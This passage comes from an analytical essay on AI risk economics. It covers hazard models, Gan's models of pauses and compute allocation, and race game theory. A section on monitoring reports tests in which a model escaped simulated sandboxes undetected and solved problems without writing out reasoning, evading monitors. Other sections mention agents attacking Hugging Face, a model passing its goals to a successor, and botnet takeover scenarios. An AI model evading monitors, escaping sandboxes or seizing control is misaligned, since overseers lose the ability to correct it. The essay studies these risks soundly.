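where k, α and β are positive constants and β is larger than α. Better technology raises the risk, and consuming a smaller share of what is possible lowers it. If γ is above 1, a society that balances consumption against safety sensibly will eventually reduce the risk fast enough to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. The steep curvature that makes Jones's planner refuse to gamble also makes a rich society willing to pay for safety.

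In their numerical example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the yearly risk today is 0.1%. The risk rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. In the long run, their formulas imply that risk falls by only 0.4% a year. Consumption grows by 0.8% a year while technology would allow 2%, so society gives up a growing share of what it could consume.

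If technology jumped ahead ten years today, humanity would skip ten years of risk. That risk would have started at 0.1% a year and grown by 2% a year, for a total of about 1.1%. Skipping it would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%. That gain is worth having, but a ten-year delay that made AGI even two percentage points safer would be worth more.

### State hazard and step hazard

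The gain from a jump depends on what kind of danger humanity faces. State hazard is danger that accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year with them brings some chance of a nuclear war. Step hazard is danger incurred by each advance to a higher level, however long the advance takes. An example is switching on the first superintelligence when nobody knows whether its goals are safe. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk".)

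In their first and simplest model, faster technological progress always reduces state hazard, provided the danger eventually falls towards zero. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each dangerous level and faces half the total risk. Stopping forever is the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. If the danger never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

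The effect of speed on step hazard depends on whether hurrying makes each step more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity must take ten steps to reach safety, and that the state hazard is 0.1% a year until then. At a pace of one step a year, each step adds a 1% risk. The totals in the table are simple sums of these risks, so they slightly overstate the overall risk. In the last column, halving the time a step takes doubles its risk.

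| Time for all ten steps | State hazard | Total risk if speed doesn't affect the steps | Total risk if hurrying makes steps more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% | 10.5% | 20.5% |
| 10 years | 1% | 11% | 11% |
| 20 years | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| 40 years | 4% | 14% | 6.5% |
| 100 years | 10% | 20% | 11% |

If speed doesn't change how dangerous each step is, going faster is always a little safer. If hurrying makes the steps more dangerous, the safest plan takes about 32 years.

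Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's first model belongs in the third column. If an AI doubled both the growth rate and the yearly risk, the planner would reach the same consumption in half the time, with the same total chance of extinction. Jones's results can therefore help decide how far to go with a dangerous technology, but not how quickly to get there.

In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth increases step hazard and there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to go. But the safest pace never falls to zero while any state hazard remains.

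This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, which hardly anyone in the AGI debate proposes, but a much weaker one for hurrying towards AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly fear a step hazard, the creation of the first superintelligence, and reaching that step sooner doesn't make it safer. AI also brings state hazards, such as models that can help people make biological weapons, but faster development would reduce those only if better defenses also arrived sooner.

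Like Ord's model of progress, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology together, which a race to AGI would not do. The result also assumes that governments respond sensibly as the danger grows. In one of their examples, safety measures improve only as time passes and don't keep up when technology accelerates, so faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. They stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth makes the world safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

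Rivalry between countries could also break the link between wealth and safety. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however much their people already consume. Greater wealth could then pay for a faster race as well as more safety research.

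## When does slowing down make AI safer, and when does it add danger?

Jones's budgets for AI safety depend on how much danger a dollar of safety work removes, which nobody has measured. Nor has anyone measured how much danger an extra month of safety work would remove, so critics of a pause ask what anyone would do with the time.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks developers could not have made good use of a slowdown in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He compares slowing down to study them with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He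 wants slower progress rather than a halt.

He changed his mind because AI has sped up AI research since about the summer of 2026, and because of the July attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The bacteria comparison is fair for technical research, but the 2023 letter also called for laboratories to agree on shared safety rules, which takes time and doesn't require strong models. The comparison can also be used against Amodei's own proposal, because if we could learn little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, we may also learn little about superintelligence from the models of 2026. A month before his essay, AI Futures compared kinds of regulation and argued that time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the danger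 is greater and smarter AI can help with the research. A rule that holds capability research to a fixed share of compute mostly adds time with weaker models.

Amodei could reply that today's models already show the failures that matter. Who is right depends on how much a month of research improves safety, and how much of that research still works on stronger models.

### A laboratory with three uses for its compute

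The economist Li Gan has built a model that makes both quantities explicit. In it, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, 50% of that compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Capability, F, runs from 0, for AI that can do all of a company's coding, to 1, for AI that beats top human experts at almost every intellectual task. Better AI does faster research, so progress accelerates. The takeoff lasts 18 months, and F rises from 0.5 to 1 in the last three.

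Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger. The danger in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of having a model of that capability in use, k is the step hazard of each unit of progress, and speed is the progress made per month. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. If the monthly dangers add up to H over the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

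Gan took most of his important inputs from the AI Futures example, in which regulation lowers the risk from 75% to about 40%. He treated that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. For the pause to lower the risk by the same amount, each month of safety research at its usual 5% share must remove 8.3% of all later danger, a figure Gan calls the fitted productivity.

These inputs are judgments, and a limit on each company's risk is not the same as a pause. The result is also optimistic by some standards. Reducing the risk by 8.3% a month compounds to 64% a year, whereas in many of Bostrom's examples the risk falls by 10% a year, although he assumes a much faster fall for a few months after AGI arrives.

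### Why two promises need productive research

Suppose that before anyone knows how productive safety research is, a regulator promises to keep danger at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because AI Futures estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

The final model, without any safety knowledge, has a state hazard of 2.82 a month. That is 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory must halve the danger 5.8 times, which takes 4.05 units of knowledge. Putting all its compute into safety would give safety research 20 times as much compute as usual, but diminishing returns mean that knowledge would grow only 2.74 times as fast, at 0.236 a month. Acquiring enough would therefore take

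4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The 18-month takeoff and the year of permitted delay give the laboratory 30 months. Less productive research takes proportionally longer, so below 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 of the fitted productivity, no rule can meet both promises. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation assumes that all compute goes to safety for 30 months, leaving none to develop the final model.

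In Gan's practical plan, the laboratory spends the first year putting all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance its models. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety. Advancing the models adds step hazard, which doubles the danger at the last step, so the plan needs one more halving than the minimum. The plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any rule would work.

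| Plan | Productivity, relative to the fitted value | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| Learn first, all spare compute goes to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| Learn first, all spare compute goes to safety | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest plan of this kind that keeps both promises | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The fall in risk from 75% to 8% understates the plan's effect because the two figures assume different productivities. At a productivity of 0.69, Gan's formulas imply a risk of about 88% at full speed.

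The 13% loss would be harder to bear than it sounds. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and the five-year loss is that low only because they would then get much better models and far more compute. Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling during those 30 months, reaching 32 times its starting level. A company with no paying customers would need someone else to fund that growth. The plan with the smallest loss is more realistic because it cuts customers off for only 7.5 months, but it requires confidence that productivity is at least at the fitted value.

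These thresholds are easier to judge as yearly rates. No rule can keep both promises unless safety research, at its usual 5% share, removes about 45% of the remaining danger each year. A rule of learning first requires about 51%. If the true rate is Bostrom's 10%, which is far below both thresholds, no rule can keep both promises.

A lower estimate of the risk doesn't lower the thresholds if the regulator reduces the ceiling in proportion. Gan got the same 0.57 and 0.69 when he did this with a full-speed risk of 5% instead of 75%. An optimist who kept the original ceiling would find it much easier to meet.

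### If early lessons fade

The results so far depend on the assumption that everything learned on weak models works equally well on strong ones. Gan also tested a case where half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end of the takeoff, and another where safety research triples in productivity as models improve. In each case, the laboratory pauses capability research for 12 months, moves that compute into safety research, and then returns to its old development schedule.

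| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works | Risk if the pause starts at once | Best time to start | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 15% | At once | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 15% | At once | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 31% | Month 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 30% | Month 9.2 | 27% |

Losing half the early knowledge doubles the remaining risk, but waiting for better models recovers at most three points. The reply to Amodei is therefore mainly a reason to expect less from an early pause, and only a weak reason to postpone it. The figure of one half is only an assumption, though, and someone who thinks hardly any early knowledge will carry over should put much more weight on later work. Losing early knowledge also makes the regulator's promises harder to keep. The plan to learn first would then need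 a productivity of 1.07, above the fitted value.

Gan's rule for a short pause shows why a late one can add danger. If the laboratory afterwards carries on as it would have done, one more month of waiting changes the total danger ahead by

w − mA.

Here w is the monthly danger from the model the laboratory already has, m is the fraction of later danger that a month of research removes, and A is the danger still ahead. At the start of the takeoff, the existing model is fairly safe and almost all the danger lies ahead, so a month of waiting removes 0.117 from a total of 1.386. The gain falls to zero in month 15.9. After that, the existing model is so dangerous that running it for another month adds more danger than the research removes.

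This conclusion depends on the company keeping that model running. AI Futures points out that a company that catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor should withdraw the model until the company has good safeguards, not merely slow down. If the company could withdraw it and continue safety research with an older model, w would be much smaller and a late pause could still help. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the takeoff is complete. If the danger continues, there is more of it left for late research to reduce, which strengthens AI Futures' argument for saving time for that research.

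### When slowing down adds danger

If safety research achieves nothing, each step in Gan's model is as dangerous taken slowly as quickly. Slowing down then changes only the state hazard, which rises with the time spent at dangerous levels.

Gan tested rules that AI Futures had proposed, along with some variants. One rule sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. In his version, customers get 67%, safety gets 25% and capability research gets less than 8%, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research does nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The table shows how much each rule changes the risk from 75%, the figure at full speed. Every rule except the last delays some level of capability by about a year.

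| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of that | Safety research does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| 12-month pause, with capability compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Capability research may use only models from 21 months earlier | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
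| More compute for safety at customers' expense, no slowdown | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

The rule on older models does worst because it slows the laboratory mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. AI Futures argues for more time at that same stage. This helps only if safety research is productive by then, because otherwise the extra time just prolongs exposure to a dangerous model.

A ceiling on monthly danger can also raise the total risk. With productivity at a quarter of the fitted value, the laboratory has to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that it falls 52 months behind schedule. The total risk rises by 20 points because the smaller monthly danger adds up over many more months. Even if the laboratory finishes within 30 months, a ceiling of 0.0492 a month permits a total risk of up to 77%, slightly more than at full speed. A regulator who cares about the total risk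 should therefore limit it as well as the monthly danger.

In Gan's tests, the minimum shares raised the risk only when the productivity of safety research was close to zero. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, they still cut the risk by 15 points. The last column of the table is therefore not a general argument against slowing down, and anyone who uses it to oppose the minimum shares has to believe that safety research is almost worthless. The increase in risk is also smaller with a slower takeoff, since the same rule adds only 1.7 points if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months.

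### Does a pause store up a dangerous jump?

The pauses in the table lower the risk even when nobody learns anything from them, because a compute overhang builds up in the meantime. People usually cite this overhang as a reason not to pause.

Suppose the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start, learns nothing in that time, and then resumes with its usual 50% share for capability research. During the pause, its weak model adds only 0.028 to the total danger. Its compute quadruples, which doubles the speed of research when it resumes. The laboratory therefore spends less time at every later, more dangerous level, which subtracts 0.201 from the total. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The same pause has no benefit if it begins in month 12.8. If it begins in month 15, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.7 points, because the laboratory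 is waiting with a much more dangerous model.

The overhang argument therefore holds only if there is a jump and haste also makes each advance more dangerous. Gan assumes that haste does not. Based on his figures, the laboratory passes through the most dangerous levels about 40% faster after the early pause. If that extra speed made each step about 25% more dangerous, the benefit of the pause would disappear. If it made each step about 40% more dangerous, the pause would raise the total risk from 75% to about 78%.

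Some increase in risk seems likely, because a team that moves faster has less time to notice a problem with one model before it builds the next. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that produces no useful research, but a weak one if research is anywhere near as productive as Gan's fitted value, at which a pause with safety work cuts the risk by about 55 percentage points.

Overhang does shorten the delay a pause produces. If the laboratory resumes with its full research budget, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months. A rule that also limits the pace afterwards prevents the jump in progress and preserves the full 12-month delay. Gan's pause with safety research leaves a risk of 20% if the laboratory resumes at full effort and 15% if it returns to its old schedule, though the second pause also starts six weeks earlier.

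Companies can build up more than compute during a pause. AI Futures proposes that they spend the pause using all their compute to serve customers, which would also bring in revenue. But it warns that companies might generate training data in advance, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Both would help a company move faster once the pause ended.

### How much can a laboratory gain without slowing down?

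The last rule in the table cuts the risk by 29 points without delaying anything, because the extra compute for safety would otherwise serve customers. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines when it is better to take that compute from capability research.

Gan first lets the laboratory withhold about two months' worth of the services customers would normally get during the takeoff. If the laboratory uses this allowance evenly, the risk falls from 75% to 58%. If it uses most of it early, the risk falls to 51%. Early safety work protects against almost all of the danger, and it takes less from customers because the models they give up are not yet very good. In the best plan Gan found, more than a third of all compute goes to safety at the start, and the share returns to 5% by the time the laboratory is halfway to the end.

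Slowing capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. But when Gan allows customers to lose six times as much, slowing down lowers the risk from 30% to between 15% and 21%, depending on how much of the freed compute can serve customers once the takeoff is over. By that stage customers have so little compute left that taking more from them does a lot of harm.

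A laboratory that already spends most of its compute on research should slow down sooner. In Gan's model, once research takes more than 64% of compute, customers lose less if extra compute for safety comes from research rather than from serving them, even when the safety effort is modest. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so the research share could be below 64%, but it suggests that slowing capability research might hurt Anthropic's customers less than rationing them further.

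### Is safety research keeping up?

Nobody has measured safety research in the units Gan's model requires, but there is evidence on whether safety methods are keeping pace with capability. The most worrying evidence is about monitoring. Companies often use one AI system to check another's actions and written reasoning and stop harmful behavior in time.

In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this kind of oversight might weaken. By December, AISI was reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties this oversight depends on were already weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

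According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous record was for problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect steps the model leaves out.

In another test, AISI researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of the rounds, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all rounds. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test shows that a once fairly reliable monitor has become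 less reliable, but it doesn't show how often a released model would try to escape, because AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards.

In Gan's terms, some knowledge gained on weaker models is fading. Reading a model's reasoning is a good safety method as long as the model needs to write its reasoning down, and models need to do so less and less. This is a reason to take the rows where half the knowledge is lost more seriously than the others, although nobody knows whether half is the right amount.

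Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has changed course partly for this reason. It used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly and investigating why models misbehave (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

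A pessimist can read these changes as a retreat from the kind of understanding most likely to carry over to a superintelligence. Amodei could answer that the teams finally have real misbehavior to study, which he says was missing in 2023. Both views are partly right, because the new work may make each month of research more productive but is also more closely tied to current models. Lindsey doesn't consider the new tools reliable enough yet to be a main line of defense.

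Other safety work has made clear progress. A universal jailbreak is a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, although they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its defenses against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all participants in its public bug-hunting program combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early.

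These results show that a determined team can greatly improve a well-defined safeguard in less than a year. But the safeguards tested were meant to stop people from misusing models, whereas Gan is concerned with a model that pursues its own goals, so making jailbreaks take 40 times as long to find doesn't make a takeover 40 times less likely.

AISI's overall view in October, set out in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), was that rapid progress in capability had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. That is a good reason to slow down if people can develop the missing practices with more time, as they did with the jailbreak defenses. It is a weaker reason if every new generation of models breaks the methods that worked on the last one. The monitoring results suggest that this does happen to some methods, so a year's pause is probably worth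 less than Gan's main scenario implies. But slowing down early would do more harm than good only if the pause were worth very little.

### Safety research that also advances capability

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. A training method that gets a model to do what its users intend makes it less likely to cause accidents and better as a research assistant. AI Futures expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. In its example, a company spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety, and the safety work advances capability as much as another 5% spent on capability research would, doubling the effective effort going into capability.

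Safety research that also advances capability can undo much of a pause. Suppose a fifth of safety compute has this spillover, and the laboratory moves its whole capability budget into safety, which then has 55% of all compute. Gan's formula implies that the frontier would still advance at about 46% of its normal speed, because research speed falls much less than the compute behind it. Such a pause still cuts the risk by 49 points in his main scenario, compared with 55 without spillover. With the same spillover, the ceiling on monthly danger raises the risk by 24 points instead of lowering it by about 10. One likely reason is that the laboratory stays under the ceiling by moving compute into safety, and some of that compute now advances the frontier.

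The companion paper compares how much risk is added by not knowing about spillover and by not knowing about productivity. A regulator has to fix the shares of compute before learning which of 13 possible versions of safety research is the real one. If customers give up about two months of services and all freed compute can serve them after the takeoff, not knowing the real version adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk in the ten versions without spillover and up to 5.9 points in the versions with it.

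Spillover matters more than productivity here because it changes how much customers lose under a rule. If safety work also advances capability, customers get better models sooner and lose less than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this could have put more into safety within the same limit on losses. Productivity changes how much safety each rule produces, but it hardly changes which rule within the limit is best. It matters much more when a regulator is deciding whether to promise both a ceiling and a deadline, because if productivity is below 0.57 of its fitted value, no division of compute can meet both.

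## Does holding back help if rivals keep going?

The laboratory in Gan's model can pause for a year without being overtaken, but real companies and countries have rivals. People who favor racing argue that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, a careful or democratic developer should get there first, and that one that holds back merely gives away its lead.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the argument for racing before attacking it. Its premises are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate everyone else), and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. A country's security would therefore depend on who controls AGI first, and a democracy that held back wouldn't prevent AGI and might let an authoritarian state make its rule permanent.

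Fear of misalignment can even strengthen the argument for staying ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of that lead to work on alignment (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A country level with its rival has no time to spare for this. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, who says nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AGI. A state can build bombs, leave them unused and retaliate if attacked. Ash argues that building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that held back couldn't answer a rival that succeeded in secret.

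### How the risk of losing control changes the game

The forum post tests this argument with a simple game. Two sides have equal chances of winning a race, and the winner gains as much as the loser loses. But the winner may also lose control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth +100, losing −100 and loss of control −300. The table gives the average result for one side.

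| Chance that the winner loses control | Neither races | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | +60 | −120 | −30 |
| 40% | 0 | −60 | −180 | −120 |

In the first two rows, racing is better for you whatever your rival does. The 10% row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and end up at −30, although they could have had 0 if both had held back. At 40%, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so neither side gains by breaking an agreement. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to leave.

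If winning is worth W and loss of control costs D, the game changes when the risk passes W / (W + D), which is 25% here. If loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Ash thought that holding back made sense only if the risk was well above 50%, but that requires winning to be at least as good as loss of control is bad. Some leaders may see it that way. One commenter pointed out that an individual who gets superintelligence quickly might live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

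The worse it would be to lose to a rival, the more confident you need to be that the rival will also hold back, though the threshold stays the same. In the 40% row, holding back is the better bet if you think your rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If losing were twice as bad, that figure would rise to 60%.

Even at a 40% risk of losing control, if your rival races, you do better by racing too (−120) than by stopping (−180). Loss of control lowers your average score by 120 points in both cases, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. A high risk therefore makes a joint halt attractive, but it doesn't make stopping alone sensible. A rival who keeps going also makes waiting for information less valuable, because waiting preserves your choice only if nobody else can take it away. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that standard investment theory predicts delay under extreme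 uncertainty, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan attributes this to a race to move first.

Roussel and colleagues model a similar choice between two states, in which racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while pausing carries none but makes winning less likely. If the states are equally capable and the winner takes all, one version of their formulas implies that a joint pause can hold once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For one state to pause while the other races, that ratio has to be at least about 8.9.

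A large lead makes restraint easier. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides behave alike, it should pause once the ratio passes about 1.4, even if the follower races. The follower, which has little chance of winning safely, keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead is useful for safety, but only if the leader uses it to pause.

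Pausing looks better in the model than it would be under a real moratorium, because a state that "pauses" in the model can still win the race, and the superintelligence it builds is then perfectly safe. Pausing in this sense is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, and nobody knows how to build superintelligence without any risk.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

In the forum game the risk is fixed, but rivalry may also raise it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams that can gain speed by skimping on precautions. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

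How far teams cut safety depends on how much they dislike each other's success. A team with full enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with half enmity values it half as much as its own. The table applies the paper's formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1, a range in which cutting corners matters as much as skill.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
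|---|---|---|---|
| Two, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. An exception is when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win. Knowledge about capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help them win. If everyone's capability is public and enmity between teams is total, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a team that is barely ahead chooses almost none.

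In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams never consider a disaster worse than defeat by a hated rival, which is an odd assumption if the disaster is human extinction. The teams would take more care if they valued their own survival above winning.

Even companies that fear disaster may race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for whoever does it. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

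This offers a fairly charitable explanation for why some executives warn of extinction and ask for regulation while still building frontier AI. The model also complicates the case for limiting companies' resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but it also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they put some of the extra into safety. With many firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see some merit in having fewer competitors, and in a cautious public project that would give private firms a reason to slow down.

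### What one laboratory can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model with a 75% risk at full speed. Three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Its chance is 55% if it is a year ahead of two tied rivals, compared with 33% if all three are tied. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

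When three laboratories compete, one that waits another month makes everyone safer but counts only its own third of the benefit, and it falls behind the others. It therefore waits only if the month would cut the total danger, about 1.39 at full speed, by at least 0.083. If one rule bound all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the wait.

| Who holds back | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
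|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory | 0.06%; its rivals choose 35% | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| All three, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's formula, if one laboratory alone decides to almost stop, the risk falls by 18 points, about a quarter of the fall if every laboratory did the same. That is a very large effect for one company, and most of it comes from the assumption that each laboratory's own models account for a third of the danger. Because of that assumption, the formula would still give a risk of about 61% if the rivals didn't react. In the forum game and in *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, only the winner's safety matters, so a careful laboratory that loses does nothing to reduce the risk.

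Whether holding back helps depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If an escaped model from any leading laboratory could cause one, fewer dangerous models means less danger. The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, didn't depend on their developer winning a race. If the outcome depends entirely on the goals of the first superintelligence, a laboratory that drops out protects nobody unless its rivals also change course.

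Economists also disagree about how rivals would react, so a company can't assume that they will slow down if it does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible promise to go slower makes competitors slow down too. In Gan's main case, rivals respond to a large slowdown but not to a small one. If the prize were smaller relative to what laboratories keep whether they win or lose, a small slowdown would make rivals speed up.

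Gan's results aren't evidence that competition causes today's pace, because he set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. A common rule also helps less if AI is less dangerous. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the rule lowers it to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no contest of this kind would make laboratories choose the 50% share, so the model fits poorly with the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% or 10%.

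He also finds that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of its own research. Real laboratories would probably publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released.

### Can restraint last without an agreement?

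The laboratories in Gan's model choose their pace once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the best AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it generally becomes more likely as the gap grows.

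Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster in a race compares with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together, they won't keep to a safe pace.
- Above (1 − g)α, which is the extra growth a firm gets from its own higher speed, racing at all times is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.
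- Between the two, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety progresses at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety progresses at 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Better safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as reducing the danger directly.

In the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing may not lose much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. But the leader also has to slow down early enough. If its AI is already far ahead of safety, it may prefer to race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would itself be dangerous. If capability has outpaced several safety practices, as AISI judged, frontier companies may already be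 in this position.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide new models for a fixed period, one that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and in the middle range pacing lasts only if that period is short enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge increases the danger because teams choose only once and can use what they know only to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond to cheating. AI companies change their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation, and it gives them a good reason to reveal what their internal models can do.

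### Would winning be worth it?

Rendall and colleagues think the usual case for racing overstates the benefits, because the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control to the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that owners could use even a perfectly obedient AGI to seize power.

Aschenbrenner's plan was for the United States to reach superintelligence first, use its lead to make the technology safe, and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. For this to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be too weak to resist them. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration wants this, and warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence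 could serve an American dictator.

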